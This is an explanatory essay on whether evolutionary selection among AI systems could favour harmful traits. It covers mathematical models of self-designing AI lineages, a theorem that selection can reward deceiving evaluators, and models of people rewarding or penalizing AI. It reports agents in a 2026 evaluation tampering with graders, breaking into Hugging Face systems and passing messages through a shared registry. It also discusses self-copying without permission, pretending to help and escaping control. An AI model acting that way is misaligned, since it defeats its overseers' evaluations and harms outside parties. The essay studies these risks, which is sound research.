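| System | Replication | Heritable variation | Selection | Independence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | People make the copies | Yes, mostly by design | By developers and customers | None |
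| Open-weight models | Anyone can make copies | Yes, through retraining and merging | By many users with different aims | Little, though nobody can recall every copy |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The program makes the copies | Yes, in their code | By tests that people chose | None |
| Models that copied themselves in experiments | Yes | Not shown to build up over generations | Not shown over generations | They could copy themselves without permission but needed existing computers |
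| Most computer viruses | Yes | Very little | By antivirus software and other defences | They spread without permission but need other people's computers |
| Programs in Tierra | Yes | Yes | By competition for memory and processor time | None outside the computer that people provided |

So AI systems are already under selection in the minimal sense. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. If that is right, Hendrycks was justified in requiring only retention. But nearly all the selection on today's commercial and open-weight models comes from people's choices, so it gives little support to his prediction that selfish systems will win.

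Selection without human choice also occurs, but mostly among programs far simpler than a language model. Tierra's programs meet every condition except independence, and they have never done much beyond copying themselves and exploiting one another. Language models have the abilities that Tierra's programs lack, and some have copied themselves in experiments, but nobody has reported a lasting lineage of such copies outside an experiment.

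This is also why no major transition has occurred. Before an AI lineage could replace or dominate people, as Szathmáry fears, it would have to reproduce without human consent, and no lineage is known to do so. For the combined individual Rainey describes to exist, human–AI pairs would have to produce similar pairs. At present, people have children and companies update models on separate schedules and for different reasons.

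Evidence against this conclusion could appear quickly. Investigators might find copies of an agent on computers whose owners never installed it, with inherited changes that helped later copies avoid removal. As of October 2026, there is no public report of such a find, but this is only moderately reassuring because the lineages best at hiding would also be the hardest to find.

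## A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

AI systems already write some of the code for later AI systems, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do. In April 2026, Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, published a mathematical model of what would happen if AI systems did all the design work and people only decided which designs to run.

### Programs on a tree

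In the model, each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, such as one design 70% of the time and another 30%. People can't set these probabilities, which follow from the program's code and the computer it runs on. But people own the computers, so they decide how much computing each program's descendants get. That amount is the program's fitness. A program with fitness 3 has three times as many successors as a program with fitness 1.

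Biological mutations are usually small and undirected, and later mutations can roughly reverse them. Populations that mutate this way tend to settle into a stable mix of genotypes. An AI system could completely redesign its successor in one generation to pursue a goal. It would also have far more designs to choose from, since the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier design, so the possible designs form a tree that grows forever, with the original program at its root.

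Fitness doesn't have to rise on such a tree. If every program proposes only one successor, there is nothing to select between, and fitness could fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on towards zero. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when offspring are like their parents. Harris admits it seems odd that a capable system would design worse successors, but a worse design can be a step towards a much better one, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

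### The lineage exponent

Suppose that program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A leads by 3 descendants to 2. After two, B leads by 4 to 3, and after five, by 32 to 3.

Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the lineage exponent. If a program has Z(t) descendants after t generations, its lineage exponent is the value that

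Z(t)^(1/t)

approaches as t grows. This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. For A, it is 1.25 after five generations and 1.01 after a hundred, and it approaches 1. For B, it is always 2. A lineage that has a higher exponent than everything else combined eventually makes up almost the whole population.

A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. So a new design can preserve or reduce its lineage's long-run potential, but can't increase it. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has fitness 1, its children's fitness is higher or lower by 1/2, its grandchildren's by a further 1/4, and so on. The fitness of a line that improves every generation approaches 2. A program whose line improved once and then got worse has fitness 1.25, which is better than the original, but its descendants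 can never exceed 1.5, and their share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

Nobody can determine a program's lineage exponent from its current score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is one attempt to estimate something similar. It scores agents by how well their descendants perform.

### Locked copies

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

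Suppose a single program with fitness 10 has ten successors, of which one is a locked copy and nine don't work. Average fitness falls from 10 to 1 in that generation. Only the locked copy has successors, and all ten of them are locked copies, so average fitness returns to 10 and stays there. If the working copy were not locked and kept producing nine failures for every working successor, average fitness would stay at 1.

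The general proof works similarly. Suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 10%. Eventually a program with fitness above 9.5 appears, say at 9.6, and its locked copies multiply by 9.6 every generation. Programs with fitness 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Unlocked programs above 9.5 turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. Locked copies above 9.5 therefore come to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works for any level between 9 and 10, however close to 10, so average fitness converges on 10.

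This guarantee is real but narrow. The highest reachable fitness is the best that this particular series of designers can reach, which may be far below the best possible. Getting there may also be slow, since a lineage multiplying by 9.6 needs about 220 generations to gain a tenfold lead over one multiplying by 9.5. The population ends up almost entirely made up of locked copies, which, like the perfect copiers in Hintze's experiments, no longer design anything new. These copies keep their high fitness only as long as people keep rewarding the same things.

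The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so successful that its successors outnumber all the locked copies made before it. If η is 10% and nearly all its successors other than locked copies are failures, almost 90% of the population can be failures, and this can happen repeatedly. People could prevent this by capping the computing that any one program's descendants receive.

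### Why selection can favour deception

The fittest programs are not necessarily the most useful. Harris proves that if the average usefulness of programs at a given fitness varies smoothly with fitness, and usefulness has upper and lower limits, then overall average usefulness converges on its value at the highest fitness. Without a lower limit, a few bad programs can outweigh all the others. If one program in a million does ten million times as much harm as an ordinary program does good, the total harm is about ten times the total good.

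Suppose people give a system resources partly because it is capable and partly because it misleads them about how good it is. Its fitness is then C + D, where C comes from capability and D from deception. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently, so any reachable level of one can occur with any reachable level of the other. If C can reach at most 10 and D at most 3, the highest reachable fitness is 13. With η-locking, average fitness converges on 13, so the average of C must converge on 10 and the average of D on 3.

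None of this requires an intention to deceive. D includes anything that wins resources by giving evaluators a false impression.

The result depends heavily on capability and deception being independent. If each point of deception lowered capability by two points, the best total would be 10, with no deception at all. If it lowered capability by only half a point, full deception would give 8.5 + 3 = 11.5, and selection would still favour it. Evaluators who catch deceptive systems and cut off their computing can also make D negative. So the theorem gives good reason to worry about deception that takes little effort and is rarely detected, but it doesn't show that all self-designing systems will become deceptive.

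### Would objective scores help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on "purely objective criteria", such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. He concedes that this wouldn't end reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But it would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators.

The proof also holds if D is what a program gains by exploiting a benchmark. If that gain is independent of capability, selection maximizes both. GenProg's score was objective too, but one program exploited it by deleting the answer files. Objective scoring therefore changes which weaknesses selection exploits. That may be an improvement, because a program that has learned to cheat on one test hasn't necessarily learned to mislead people.

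But cheating on a test can also harm people outside it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents had to capture a "flag" from a target program, which is about as objective as a criterion gets. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The case is therefore better evidence that agents will attack an objective score than that selection made them do it.

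The model shows how an objective score can select for bad conduct without any deception. Each copy of an AI system either completes a task or obeys a rule that gets in the way of it, and only those that do what is rewarded that time are copied. Suppose an automated scorer rewards only completed tasks. A lineage in which 80% of copies complete the task and 20% obey the rule grows 80% as fast as one that always completes the task. Whatever its designers intended, the lineage that ignores the rule has more than nine times as many copies after ten generations.

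If people judge the copies instead and reward obeying the rule in one generation out of five, a lineage that always ignores the rule dies out after five generations on average. Obeying the rule 20% of the time works best, as in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, but only because every copy in a generation faces the same judgment. If each copy had its own evaluator, always completing the task would work best.

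Objective scores are therefore safest where they measure everything that matters, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. For most jobs, they leave out rules that people care about, and selection favours systems that break those rules when that raises the score.

### Communication and learning

Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. It leaves out communication between systems, alliances between lineages, and the reuse or merging of code from different branches. In the model, people and programs also don't adapt to each other's behavior.

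Lineages on Harris's tree can't communicate, so each has to discover a trick for itself. This omission matters because the agents in the OpenAI evaluation turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Messages could also spread good behaviour. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) suggests that an aligned agent should be able to detect problematic behaviour and explain it to other agents. Brennan and colleagues' model leaves out such exchanges but lets a lineage learn from people.

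In their simplest version, the lineage keeps count of how often a situation has come up, n, and how often completing the task was the rewarded choice, k. It then completes the task with probability

(1 + k)/(2 + n)

If a rule applies and people never reward breaking it, the chance that a copy breaks it falls to about 1% after 100 rounds. More generally, the lineage's behaviour converges on whatever people reward. Brennan and colleagues call this "socialization" and stress that it works equally well when people reward bad conduct.

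In this model, a long history of good behaviour delays the effect of a scorer that rewards only completed tasks, but doesn't prevent it. Ten further rounds of training with such a scorer raise the chance of breaking the rule from 1% to about 10%, and a hundred raise it to 50%. The chance rises even faster in a lineage that forgets its early experience.

### When people can reward and punish

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model people and AI systems that affect each other's growth. Each copy of an AI system can use some of its resources to help people or use all of them to make more copies. Helping normally slows a lineage's growth. But the lineage's copies share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. People may then restore the ones that helped, which makes helping a bit like insurance.

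In the simplest case, people restore only the helpful copies, and the others can't recover by themselves. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c the share of resources that helping uses up, and f the share of copies that help. The lineage's long-run growth is proportional to

f^p × (1 − cf)^(1 − p)

The first factor is what survives failures, and the second is what remains after subtracting the resources used for helping. The product is highest at f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p is larger than c. If failures occur in 2% of generations (p = 0.02) and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources (c = 0.1), selection favours a lineage in which 20% of copies help (f = 0.2).

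That is not much help, and it disappears easily. With the same numbers, selection favours no help at all if people choose which copies to restore with less than about 86% accuracy, or if a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. A growing AI population can also spread human support too thinly for it to be worth earning. Even when some copies keep helping, the benefit may not outweigh the harm the others do.

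People can also limit the reproduction of systems they judge unhelpful. In Lo and Zhao's comparison of four kinds of system, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. The table shows each kind's growth rate, where 1 is the rate for a selfish system that nobody penalizes.

| Growth lost by systems judged unhelpful | Selfish | Really helps | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
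|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | **0.89** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | **0.82** | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Really helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties backfire because evaluators sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake but never penalize the pretenders. If evaluators made mistakes only 2% of the time, any penalty above about 10% would work, even a complete ban. But if pretending were easier than really helping, no penalty would be enough. This bears on Harris's deception result because it suggests that people can sometimes select against deception without giving up human judgment, provided they evaluate systems accurately and make pretending difficult.

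The effect may not last after people lose control over which systems reproduce. Suppose helping reduces growth by 5% each generation and people support helpful and selfish systems equally. After 50 AI generations, or 25 years at six months each, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to a selfish one, would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

Lo and Zhao assume that the copies in a lineage act independently and don't think strategically. A system that understood the penalties might help people only until control ended, and copies that could communicate might coordinate to do the same. Nobody has good estimates of how often shared failures will occur or how much of a disadvantage helping will be, so Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.
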